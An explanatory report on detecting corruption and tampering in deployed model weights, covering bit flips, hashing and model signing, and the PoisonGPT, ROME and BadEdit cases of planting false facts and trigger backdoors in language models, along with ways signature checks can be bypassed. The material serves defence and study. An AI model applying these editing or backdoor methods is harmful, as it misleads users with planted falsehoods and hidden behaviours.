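# Detecting tampering or corruption in the weights of deployed AI models

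## How a deployed model's weights can change and how a check works

A neural network turns input into output using a large set of stored numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. A company that deploys the model copies the weights to the machines that serve its users and runs the network there, which engineers call inference. The weights can change before the next release, even though nobody intends them to. A stray particle or an ageing transistor can cause a bit flip, which turns a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. An attacker can cause bit flips deliberately, and a person with write access to the files or the running program can overwrite the weights directly. Any of these changes can happen without the machine reporting an error. The model then keeps answering, perhaps with nonsense or perhaps with one wrong fact among thousands of right ones. A wrong value,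 stored or computed, that raises no error is usually called silent data corruption.

Nearly all detection methods compare the weights in use with a reference value that the operator recorded while the weights were good. The reference value may be, for example, a complete copy of the weights or a short number computed from them. The usefulness of a check depends mostly on where along the weights' route the operator makes it and on what caused the change.

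### The route from file to arithmetic unit

Each weight in a 16-bit format takes two bytes. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up times, gives the example of a model with 1.8 billion weights, which fills about 3.6 GB. A model with 405 billion weights would fill 810 GB.

These bytes start out as files on a disk or a network drive. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, load them. The programs read the weights one tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix) at a time into host memory, the computer's main memory, then copy them to the memory of the GPU, the chip that runs the model. The whole start-up took about 50 seconds for models under 10 billion weights and about 300 seconds for models above 400 billion.

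The main danger to weights stored on disk is that someone replaces them. Anyone who can write to the storage, or who controls the site a company downloads its model from, can supply different weights. A failing drive can also damage the original weights.

Host memory is easy to overlook as a place where weights can be corrupted. The operating system keeps a copy of the weights there, in the page cache, to avoid reading them from disk again. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a 16.38 GB model started in about 11 seconds when the cache held its weights, and in 201 seconds from a network drive after the cache had been emptied. If a bit flips in the cached copy, restarting the server doesn't clear the fault, because the server loads the same flipped bit again even though the file on disk is intact.

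The weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, and the chip rereads them for each piece of text it generates. A flipped bit in a weight remains until someone reloads the model. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compared such flips with passing errors in a calculation. With no bits flipped, the three models tested solved an average of 42.43% of HumanEval's programming problems. Flipping one bit in an intermediate result while the model was processing the prompt lowered the average to 40.18%. Flipping one bit in a weight at the same stage, which distorted everything the model computed afterwards, lowered it to 38.23%.

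The arithmetic units, which multiply the weights by the data, come last. A defective multiplier can return a wrong product from correct weights, even though every check on the stored weights passes. Detecting this error requires checking the calculation itself, using a method such as algorithm-based fault tolerance, which compares sums that must agree if a matrix multiplication is correct.

A check of the weights in one location covers only the copy stored there. Spoczynski (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, points out that security checks have traditionally run as separate processes on the CPU, while large models run mostly on GPUs. If the CPU checks the copy in host memory, it does not examine the copy in GPU memory.

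### Accidents, memory attacks and edits

Accidental faults come from high-energy particles, wear and manufacturing defects. Which bits they affect does not depend on what the bits represent, and many of these faults do little harm.

An attack that disturbs memory also flips bits, but in places the attacker has chosen. The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the weights and may only need to run an ordinary program on the same machine. Rowhammer gives the attacker limited control because only some cells will flip, but a few flips may be enough. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory.

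Someone with software access, such as an employee or an intruder with stolen credentials, can write any value to any number of weights. This allows subtler changes, such as a knowledge edit, which is a small alteration meant to change what a model says about one fact and nothing else. Such a person may also be able to rewrite the reference value to match the new weights, which accidental corruption will not do.

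### What one flipped bit does to a number

The damage from a flip depends on which bit it hits and on the number format. In 16-bit floating point (FP16), one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent *e* and ten hold a fraction *f*. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has *e* = 14 and *f* = 0. The top exponent bit counts for 16, so flipping it raises *e* to 30 and changes the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes the weight to about 0.5005.

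Many deployed models store their weights as small integers to save memory, usually in two's complement notation. In this notation, the top bit of an 8-bit integer counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 23 is 16 + 4 + 2 + 1, so its top bit is 0. Flipping that bit, which acts as the sign, changes the number to 23 − 128 = −105.

| Format | Value before | Bits before | Bits after | Value after |
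|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.5 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer | 23 | 00010111 | 10010111 | −105 |

To get the weight, the program multiplies the integer by a scale that all the weights in a layer share. With a scale of 0.01, the flip moves the weight from 0.23 to −1.05, which is a large but bounded error. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the general rule that a flip in an integer adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whereas a flip in a floating-point exponent multiplies the value. Integer formats are most vulnerable at the shared scale, because damage there distorts the whole layer.

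In experiments, the most harmful bit flips have been in the exponent. Huang and colleagues flipped single bits in the intermediate FP16 results of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and measured its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 62.79% with flips in the top exponent bit and between 80.46% and 92.89% with flips at other positions. (The undisturbed model scored 84.00% in their main experiment, so some of that spread is probably noise.) *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect during the training of a small model.

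Studies agree less about which number format best withstands bit flips. Huang and colleagues rank integers first, then FP16, then 32-bit floating point, and bfloat16 last. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, and flipping the highest of them turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) ranks bfloat16 ahead of FP16, but it covers permanent hardware faults during training, when later steps can repair some of the damage. A deployed model's weights get no such repair, so the ranking by Huang and colleagues, which comes from inference, is the better guide here.

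### Checksum, hash, keyed hash, signature

A checksum is a short value computed from data so that a change in the data usually changes the value. The simplest checksum is a sum, which is 44 for the four integer weights 12, −5, 7 and 30. If the sign bit of 12 flips, that weight becomes −116 and the sum becomes −84, which no longer matches the recorded 44. But if the lowest bits of 12 and 7 both flip, those weights become 13 and 6, and the sum is still 44. Someone who knows how the checksum is computed can choose changes that keep it the same. The glossary entry *error detection code*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes codes of this family as a way to detect unintentional changes.

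A cryptographic hash closes that gap. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) requires that nobody can feasibly find data that match a given hash value, or two different pieces of data with the same value. SHA-256, one of the functions in the standard, condenses a file of any practical size to 256 bits, and a change to even one weight will almost certainly produce a different result. It would catch both changes in the example. The computer has to process every byte to calculate the hash, and a single hash over a whole file doesn't show where a change is. Computing a separate hash for each tensor shows which tensors changed.

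Hashing involves no secret, so an intruder who can replace both the weights and the recorded hash can make them match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) specifies one version, HMAC, for NIST. The computer hashes the key together with the data, then hashes the key together with the result. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the right value for altered weights. However, whoever does the checking needs the same key and could use it to forge values, so a keyed hash can't prove to an outsider that the weights are unaltered.

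Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a publisher creates a digital signature, typically by hashing the data and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone can then verify the signature with the matching public key. Signatures suit a model file that thousands of strangers download, while keyed hashes suit a machine that must quickly check small blocks of its own memory.

A valid signature shows who signed the weights and that they haven't changed since, but it is not evidence that they were harmless when signed. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in language models, tests a check based on a signed list of hashes. The check accepted the original model and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six tensors that the attack had changed. *BadEngram* acknowledges that the check would miss a malicious model that the publisher had signed, a compromise of the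 signing process, and any change made after verification.

### Protecting the reference value, and the time between checks

Each of these methods depends on something the attacker must not be able to alter: the recorded value for a checksum or plain hash, the key for a keyed hash, and the verifier's copy of the public key for a signature. A checksum kept in the same memory as the weights is exposed to the same attack. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to RADAR, a scheme that gives each group of weights a two-bit checksum, because an attacker who also targets the checksum can defeat it with one additional fault. The reference value must also be taken before the weights are damaged, or the check will accept the damaged weights as correct.

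Some methods try to work without a clean reference. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes a search for a single damaged weight. If an intact copy of the model is available, the search compares it with the damaged model, which is meant to identify the exact parameter. If there is no intact copy, the search tests how sensitive the damaged model is to scaling in different parts of the network, which is meant to identify only the block of layers that contains the fault.

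Even a perfect comparison verifies the weights only at the moment it runs. Suppose a server checks its weights once an hour and answers 10,000 requests in that time. A bit flip at a random moment will go unnoticed for half an hour on average, and about 5,000 answers will come from damaged weights before the next check. If an attacker changes the weights and restores the original values before the next check, that check will not detect the change.

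The gap closes only if the chip checks data every time it reads them. Checking small blocks adds memory traffic because each block needs its own check value, while checking large blocks makes the processor wait for a whole block to arrive. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for chips that run models with low-precision integer weights. The design hides a 36-bit keyed check value in the lowest bits of each 256-byte unit of 4-bit weights. The chip can start calculating with a unit once that unit and the next have passed their checks, but it holds back the results until a 128-bit check value for the whole 8-kilobyte segment has also matched. For reading the weights of a model with half a billion parameters, this added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a similar design with separate check values. These figures come from tests of a circuit design, and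 operators cannot add such a circuit to the GPUs they already own.

### How to measure a check

Coverage is the share of changes of a given kind that a check detects, and it can vary greatly between kinds. The plain sum over the four example weights detects any flip of a single bit, because each flip changes the total by a power of two. Two flips cancel in 26 of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 bits, so coverage of random pairs is about 95%. An attacker who chooses the pair can always use one of those 26, so coverage against that attacker is zero.

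Published coverage figures also measure different things, so the two methods that Huang and colleagues report on can't be ranked by their figures. For a checksum on selected matrix multiplications, they report 80% to 90%, which is the share of lost accuracy that the protection recovers. For a second method, which generates the first piece of the answer twice and compares the results, they report 82.20%, which is the share of harmful faults that the comparison catches.

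A false alarm is a warning when nothing has changed. Exact comparisons of stored bits rarely cause one unless the reference value is damaged or someone forgot to renew it after an update. Checks on floating-point calculations are more prone to false alarms because rounding makes correct results differ slightly, so the check must allow some tolerance. Tightening the tolerance catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. Running checks more often also produces more of them. At a thousand checks a second, a false-alarm rate of one in a million means a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

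Detection delay is the interval between a change to the weights and the alarm. It is best measured in answers served as well as in seconds, because a busy server can give many harmful answers in a minute.

Overhead is the extra time, memory or hardware that a check needs, and a check that adds little of one may add a lot of another. Comparing two first outputs lengthened the wait for the first piece of an answer by 3.37%. Huang and colleagues give no running time for their selective checksum, only that it covers about 31% of the multiplication work. Velčický and colleagues store weights in a longer code so that an attacker must flip more bits. This adds negligible time, but the weights take up at least 50% more memory. SILK also affects the model's predictions, because hiding the checks alters the weights slightly. The model's perplexity, a measure of its average error in predicting text,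 rose by less than 0.4%.

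## Signed model files: checking weights before they are loaded

The earliest an operator can check a model's weights is before loading, while they are still files. The usual method is model signing. The publisher hashes the files and signs the list of hashes, and the operator checks the downloaded files against that list. The signed list is the reference value, and an intruder can't forge it without being able to sign as the publisher.

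Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed a common signing tool within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first full release on 4 April 2025. A specification of the signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed in June. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, including a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1.

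### From file hashes to a verified model

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and NVIDIA follows it in these steps:

1. The publisher's tool computes a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, of each file in the model's folder.
2. The tool lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The tool signs the manifest with a private key. One signature covers everything, because a changed file no longer matches its hash and a changed hash invalidates the signature.
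4. The publisher releases the manifest and signature as a separate file beside the model. The model files stay as they were, so software that knows nothing about signing can still load them.
5. Before loading the model, the user's tool verifies the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later release of the tool, gives the two checks in that order.

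The manifest can also cover files other than the weights. A language model comes with configuration files, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and often a template that arranges the user's text into a prompt. Someone who edits the template can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested such an attack against a deployment that signed only some of its files, and the signature check did not protect the templates. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would have stopped the attack, but according to the paper, open model hubs rarely work this way.

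The user's software also has to reject a model whose signature is missing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. His proposed check for KServe, a widely used program for serving models, therefore has a strict mode in which the server won't start if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. However, this mode also lets the same attacker keep the service from starting.

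### Long-lived keys and verified identities

OMS lets publishers choose how to identify themselves. Traditionally, a publisher signs with a private key that it may use for years. NVIDIA's users download a certificate containing the matching public key and give it to the verification tool. Downloading a fresh copy of the certificate from the same site as the model gives little protection if an intruder controls that site, so it is better to use a copy obtained earlier or from another source. The main risk is that someone steals the private key and signs anything they like in the publisher's name until users stop accepting the key.

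The alternative uses Sigstore, a set of code-signing services that replace the stored key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a company signs a newly trained model. The training program presents a token from an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, that shows which person or automated job is signing. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. To verify the model, a user specifies the expected identity and provider. Google (2025) argues that this suits ordinary developers, who don't want to manage keys and replace stolen ones. There is no long-lived key to steal, but someone who takes over the account or the automated job can still sign as its owner.

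Sigstore also records each signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that allows entries to be added but not removed. The publisher releases a proof of inclusion with the model, and the user's tool checks it to confirm that the log contains the signature. The log entry allows the signature to be verified even after the certificate expires.

The log can also expose signatures that shouldn't exist. If an employee secretly signs an altered model with the company's identity, users' tools will accept it, but the signature will appear in the public log, where the company can find it. This helps only if somebody at the company watches for unexpected entries.

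### How long hashing takes

Checking a signature is quick, and nearly all the time goes into reading and hashing the weights. Sigstore published timings from single runs of an early version of the tool. On a server with 48 virtual processors, verifying the 14 GB model Falcon-7B took 11.8 seconds when the tool hashed the data in sequence. Verifying an 8 KB model took 0.6 seconds, so hashing the 14 GB took about 11.2 seconds, or 1.25 GB per second.

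A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. At the measured speed of 1.25 GB per second, hashing it would take 112 seconds. Spoczynski reports a slower speed for hashing on a CPU, with 100 GB taking several minutes.

SHA-256 must process its input in order because each step uses the previous result, so computing a single hash uses only one processor. The tool can split the files into 1 GB pieces, called shards, and hash many at once. The table shows the same calculation for each of Sigstore's measurements.

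| Machine | Hashing method | Measured time to verify 14 GB | Estimated hashing time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual processors, 200 GB of memory | In sequence | 11.8 s | 112 s |
| 48 virtual processors, 200 GB of memory | Parallel shards | 1.8 s | 12 s |
| 2 virtual processors, 4 GB of memory | In sequence | 122 s | 20 min |
| 2 virtual processors, 4 GB of memory | Parallel shards | 123 s | 20 min |

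The 12-second estimate assumes that storage can deliver nearly 12 GB per second, which is faster than most single drives. The large server had enough memory to hold the whole 14 GB file, so it may not have been reading from disk. On the small machine, the disk was probably the limit, which would explain why parallel hashing saved no time.

Very small shards slow down hashing and make the manifest large. *change default shard size to 1GB* (Schrock, 2025) raised the tool's default from about 1 MB to 1 GB, which made hashing 5% to 87% faster and the manifest 99.9% smaller. For a 140 GB model, the manifest shrinks from about 140,000 hashes to 140. The larger shards locate damage less precisely, since a mismatch now narrows it only to a gigabyte of weights.

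Hashing a model adds the least time when it is done during the download, while the data are already passing through the computer. Kliukovkin measured this with SHA-256 and files the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. Downloading 140 GB took 2,220 seconds, and hashing the data as they arrived added no measurable time. Hashing them in a separate pass afterwards raised the total to 3,407 seconds, an increase of 53%. That second pass ran at about 118 MB per second, close to the limit of the test machine's disk. With a 14 GB model, which fitted in memory, the separate pass added 7%.

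*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes the weights entirely on the GPU, after they have arrived in GPU memory, so it also catches changes made on the way there from the disk. It uses a Merkle tree: the GPU hashes blocks of 8,192 bytes independently, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. It can process thousands of blocks at the same time. The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The largest gains came with hash functions other than SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions to speed up. For the largest model tested, with 1.6 billion weights, the fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory.

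A Merkle tree also reduces the computation needed to update the hash when the weights change. If a 140 GB model is split into about 17 million blocks, the tree above them has about 25 levels. When one block changes, the GPU needs to recompute only that block's hash and one hash at each level. But the final value differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so the publisher has to sign a value computed the same way.

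### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature ties a model file's exact bytes to the named signer. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) calls this an integrity claim and distinguishes it from two other claims a signer might make. A provenance claim covers how the signer produced the model and from what inputs, and a property claim covers a property of the finished model, such as its benchmark score. Signing these claims protects them from undetected alteration but doesn't verify that they are true.

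Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists preventing model and dataset poisoning among the aims of signing. Signing can protect against someone swapping the weights or data afterwards, but not against a model that was already poisoned when its publisher signed it. Google states that its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The makers of PoisonGPT, a model with a deliberately edited fact, could have signed it themselves, and it would have passed verification for anyone who accepted their key.

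An attacker may also be able to use a genuine signature. Kliukovkin describes an attacker who controls the storage and replaces the current model with an older version that the publisher also signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. A different model from the same publisher would also pass the signature check. To prevent these substitutions, the operator has to specify the model's name and version as well as the signer.

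The files can also change after the check. KServe keeps them in storage that other programs in the same group can reach. If only the model server restarts, it loads the files again without a new check. Eclypsium and NVIDIA have also demonstrated changes to the copy in memory, which leave the signature valid.

### Quantized, merged and converted models

Many people run a version of a model that someone other than the original publisher has quantized, which means stored with fewer bits per weight. Quantizing changes almost every byte, so none of the hashes that the publisher signed match the new files. Merging two models, for instance by averaging their weights, has the same effect. Converting a model to another file format also changes the file's hash, even when every number is preserved.

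Each new version needs its own hashes and signature. Spoczynski estimates that hashing 10,000 variants of 50 GB each, one after another on a CPU, would take 50 to 100 hours. Small add-on files, such as the adapters produced by LoRA, a fine-tuning method, are easier to handle. The base model's files don't change, so their signature stays valid and only the adapter needs a new one.

If a volunteer quantizes a company's model and signs the result, the signature identifies the volunteer but doesn't show that the file was made faithfully from the company's weights. A dishonest volunteer could insert a backdoor before signing, and the signature would still be valid. To check this, a user would have to quantize the original again and get exactly the same file.

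In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often published information is enough to reproduce a model file. They studied the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for running models on personal computers. Two repositories contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce its file. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings, because the GGUF format has no field for it.

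These settings matter because they can change the result of quantizing. The program groups weights into blocks and searches for the scale that lets a few bits per weight represent each block with the least error. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. This tiny difference can make the search choose another scale, which changes the stored bytes even though nobody has tampered with the weights.

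Despite the zero, some files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that described their inputs and at first could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After they worked out the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision the publisher had used for each tensor, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting gave identical output on every platform they tested and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. If publishers adopted that setting and signed a list of their inputs, outsiders could check most new files by hash.

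Accepting a near match instead of an exact reproduction would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for harmless differences between compilers. In a model with 70 billion weights, that is 140 million weights. A targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words also escaped their statistical test. Requiring exact reproduction would catch both kinds of change, but it would not catch a source model designed to misbehave only after quantizing, because quantizing it correctly would also produce the harmful file.

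### Adoption by late 2026

Model publishers have adopted signing faster than operators have adopted signature checking. NVIDIA marks signed models in NGC with a badge, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OMS has also been built into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that operators still had to set up verification by hand. Red Hat distributes an add-on that checks signatures before a model server starts, but only on servers that an operator has marked for checking. Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe was still under review.

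The gap is wider on open model hubs. *Conjunctive Poisoning* found in August that users of these hubs treat templates and configuration files as freely editable, which makes it hard to sign a release as a whole. A signature on the original weights is also of little help in checking the quantized files that many people download.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in hardware-isolated environments, proposed a standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It lets a model's builder send encrypted weights to a customer's machines and have the decryption key released only after a check that the software and hardware are approved. The main aim is to stop customers from copying valuable weights, but the check also prevents a modified serving program from decrypting them.

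*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The customer's server requests a single-use challenge from a key service. The server's hardware then produces an attestation, a signed report of the software it has started, tied to that challenge so that nobody can reuse an old report. The key service checks the report against the manifest and, if everything matches, encrypts the key so that only that server can read it.

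In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes a manifest signed by both the builder and the party that runs the key service. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software. It can also link to an OMS signature, which connects the weights to their publisher. The server must renew its permission regularly, or stop serving and erase the key.

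The public demonstration tests much less than this. It runs the key service and the model server's logic in one ordinary Python program, with a placeholder key and synthetic evidence in place of a report from real hardware. In Siddique's run, the program released the key for the approved software and withheld it when the software's identifier changed. The run used no model weights. All 91 accompanying test cases passed, but they also use synthetic certificates and omit the cryptographic check of a GPU's report. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers.

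Even on real hardware, the key service can't detect a forged report if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip. Siddique notes that approved serving software can still export the weights if it has a function for doing so.

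## PoisonGPT and the search for edited facts in a model

A signature check can't reveal tampering if the publisher altered the weights before signing them, or if the weights are unsigned. The user then has to look for the change in the model itself. In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed how easily such a change can go unnoticed.

### The PoisonGPT demonstration

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the Moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, the first human in space. It still answered another question in the demonstration correctly.

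They uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which is the real group's name without the "h". Hugging Face allows only EleutherAI's administrators to upload under the correct name, so the trick relied on users overlooking the missing letter. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly called the model malicious.

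Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on one benchmark, ToxiGen, and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%. They concluded that a site screening uploads by benchmark would have accepted the edited model. That is probably right, but ToxiGen is a weak test of the edit's side effects because it measures how well a model recognises hateful statements, which is unrelated to the Moon landing. Checking a signature from EleutherAI before loading the model would have exposed the substitution without any benchmark.

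### What ROME changes

Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from 2022. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. ROME picks one weight matrix *W* in the feed-forward part of a middle layer and adds a second matrix to it:

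*W*′ = *W* + *u v*ᵀ

Here *u* is a column of numbers and *v*ᵀ is a row. Their product is a full-sized matrix in which every row is a multiple of *v*ᵀ, which is what "rank one" means. If *u* is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), the added matrix has the rows (0.2, 0.6, −0.4) and (−0.1, −0.3, 0.2). In GPT-J the matrix has 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 67 million weights, but the 20,480 numbers in *u* and *v* describe the whole change.

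Anyone with a clean copy can therefore easily find a ROME edit. Subtracting the clean weights from the suspect ones leaves zeros everywhere except in one matrix, which holds about 1% of GPT-J's weights. In that matrix, the rows of the difference are multiples of one another, apart from rounding error.

This comparison is much harder if somebody fine-tunes or quantizes the model after editing it, because the edit is then only a small part of the difference. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) also demonstrates a ROME edit made directly in GPU memory, which a comparison of the stored files would miss.

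Other editing methods leave different traces. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads its change over several layers and can alter a thousand facts at once. AlphaEdit does the same but shapes the change to disturb other knowledge as little as possible. MEND and MALMEN train a second neural network to compute the weight changes.

### Harmful edits in published experiments

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, planted false statements, such as that vaccines contain microchips, in five open models with seven or eight billion weights. After edits with ROME, the models gave the planted answer to between 45% and 90% of direct questions about everyday falsehoods. Llama 3 8B had the highest rate, up from 1% before the edits, and also gave the planted answer to 70% of rephrased questions. Retraining a single layer was less consistent, with success rates from 29% to 88%.

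The same team also planted biased sentences. Adding a single one about gender to Llama 3 with ROME made the model's answers about race, religion and sexual orientation more biased as well. Yet harmful ROME edits left the model's average scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning within 1.3 percentage points of the original. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered one of those scores by 2.5 points. A small drop on a benchmark therefore doesn't indicate that an edit was malicious.

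Questions about individual facts can reveal more damage than broad benchmarks do. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to plant facts in a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. The edited model gave the planted answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of its answers to unrelated control questions stayed the same. Its scores on broad benchmarks moved by less than three points. When a planted fact was one step in a question that required several, the model reached the answer that followed from the edit only 21% of the time. Contradictions between related answers are therefore a possible clue to an edit, although unedited models contradict themselves too.

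Side effects on GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, seem to be much milder. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), by Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, reports that ROME edits lowered GPT-J's accuracy on a set of unrelated facts from 81.0% to 79.4%. The two results come from different models and control questions, so neither gives a general figure for the side effects of a ROME edit.

An edit can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) changed one matrix in each of three layers, about 2% of the weights of GPT2-XL and 3% of those of GPT-J. With the trigger present, both models produced the attacker's chosen kind of output at least 96% of the time on each of four tasks. Without the trigger, they behaved almost normally. GPT2-XL's score on an unrelated set of questions fell from 44.5% to 44.3%, whereas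 backdoors planted by ordinary retraining lowered it to 33–39%.

Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoors. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean data for two of the tasks, the triggers still worked 85% to 100% of the time. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore keep the backdoor and make it harder to find by comparison with a clean copy, since almost every weight will have changed.

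### Testing a fact already under suspicion

*Has this Fact been Edited?* introduced a way to test individual facts without a clean copy of the suspect model. The tester gives the model a fact as an unfinished sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and records the hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the last layer produces for the final word, and the 1,000 highest probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. A classifier trained on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts then predicts whether an edit produced the answer.

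The method works because edits tend to make a model overconfident. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT2-XL. The original model gave its own answers an average probability of 0.045, and after ROME edits it gave the planted answers an average of 0.87. In Llama 3.2, a newer model, the average rose only from about 0.00002 to 0.0002. The overconfidence may therefore be weaker in newer models than in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which *Has this Fact been Edited?* tested.

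The results below are for GPT-J with both kinds of evidence. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged facts that were edited, with recall, the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Random guessing would score about 50%. The test used two collections of facts, zsRE and CounterFact. Because it had equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the false-alarm rate is recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

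| Editing method | F1, zsRE | F1, CounterFact | Unedited facts flagged, zsRE | Unedited facts flagged, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 13% | 20% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 23% | 39% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 23% | 38% |

A harder test paired each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same answer. For example, if an edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the classifier also had to judge the true statement that Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin. For MEMIT edits and the zsRE facts, F1 fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. At the reported recall of 91.1%, this means the classifier wrongly flagged about 64% of the unedited facts. It seems to respond partly to the answer, not only to signs of editing.

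The classifier transferred well between related models. After training on edits to GPT-J, it reached an F1 of 91% to 93% on ROME edits to GPT-JT, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned to follow instructions. A tester can therefore train the classifier on edits to a public base model and apply it to somebody else's fine-tuned version. Training on one collection of facts and testing on the other also worked for ROME and MEMIT, with F1 scores between 70% and 91%, but for MALMEN the F1 was as low as 6.8%.

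In all these tests, the tester knows which editing method the attacker used. The study left detection across methods and detection of fine-tuning edits for future work. Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier on GPT2-XL and report high accuracy on ROME and MEMIT edits, but poor results on methods it wasn't trained on. An attacker who invents a new method, or picks one the tester didn't expect, may well escape detection.

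The classifier doesn't always need access to the model's internals. In most cases it lost little accuracy when it used only the ten highest probabilities instead of the 1,000, so a tester could apply it to a hosted model whose API returns the top ten.

### From one fact to a whole model

Each run of the classifier checks one fact, which the tester has to supply. To search a whole model, the tester would need a list of everything an attacker might have changed. Suppose the list has a million facts and somebody has edited one of them with ROME. At the rates for zsRE, the classifier would very probably flag the edited fact, but it would also flag about 14,000 others. A person checking one a minute would need about 230 hours. At the rates for CounterFact, there would be 87,000 false alarms, and for MEMIT edits at least 126,000.

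A shorter list of facts keeps the number of false alarms manageable. With 1,000 facts about drug doses, for example, the ROME classifier would raise between 14 and 87. But a tester who knows the right doses doesn't need a classifier, because they can ask the model for the doses and look for wrong answers. The classifier is most useful when nobody has a trusted answer to compare with, or when the model has given a wrong answer and its owner wants to know where it came from. Signs of editing would point to tampering, and a lack of them to errors in the training data.

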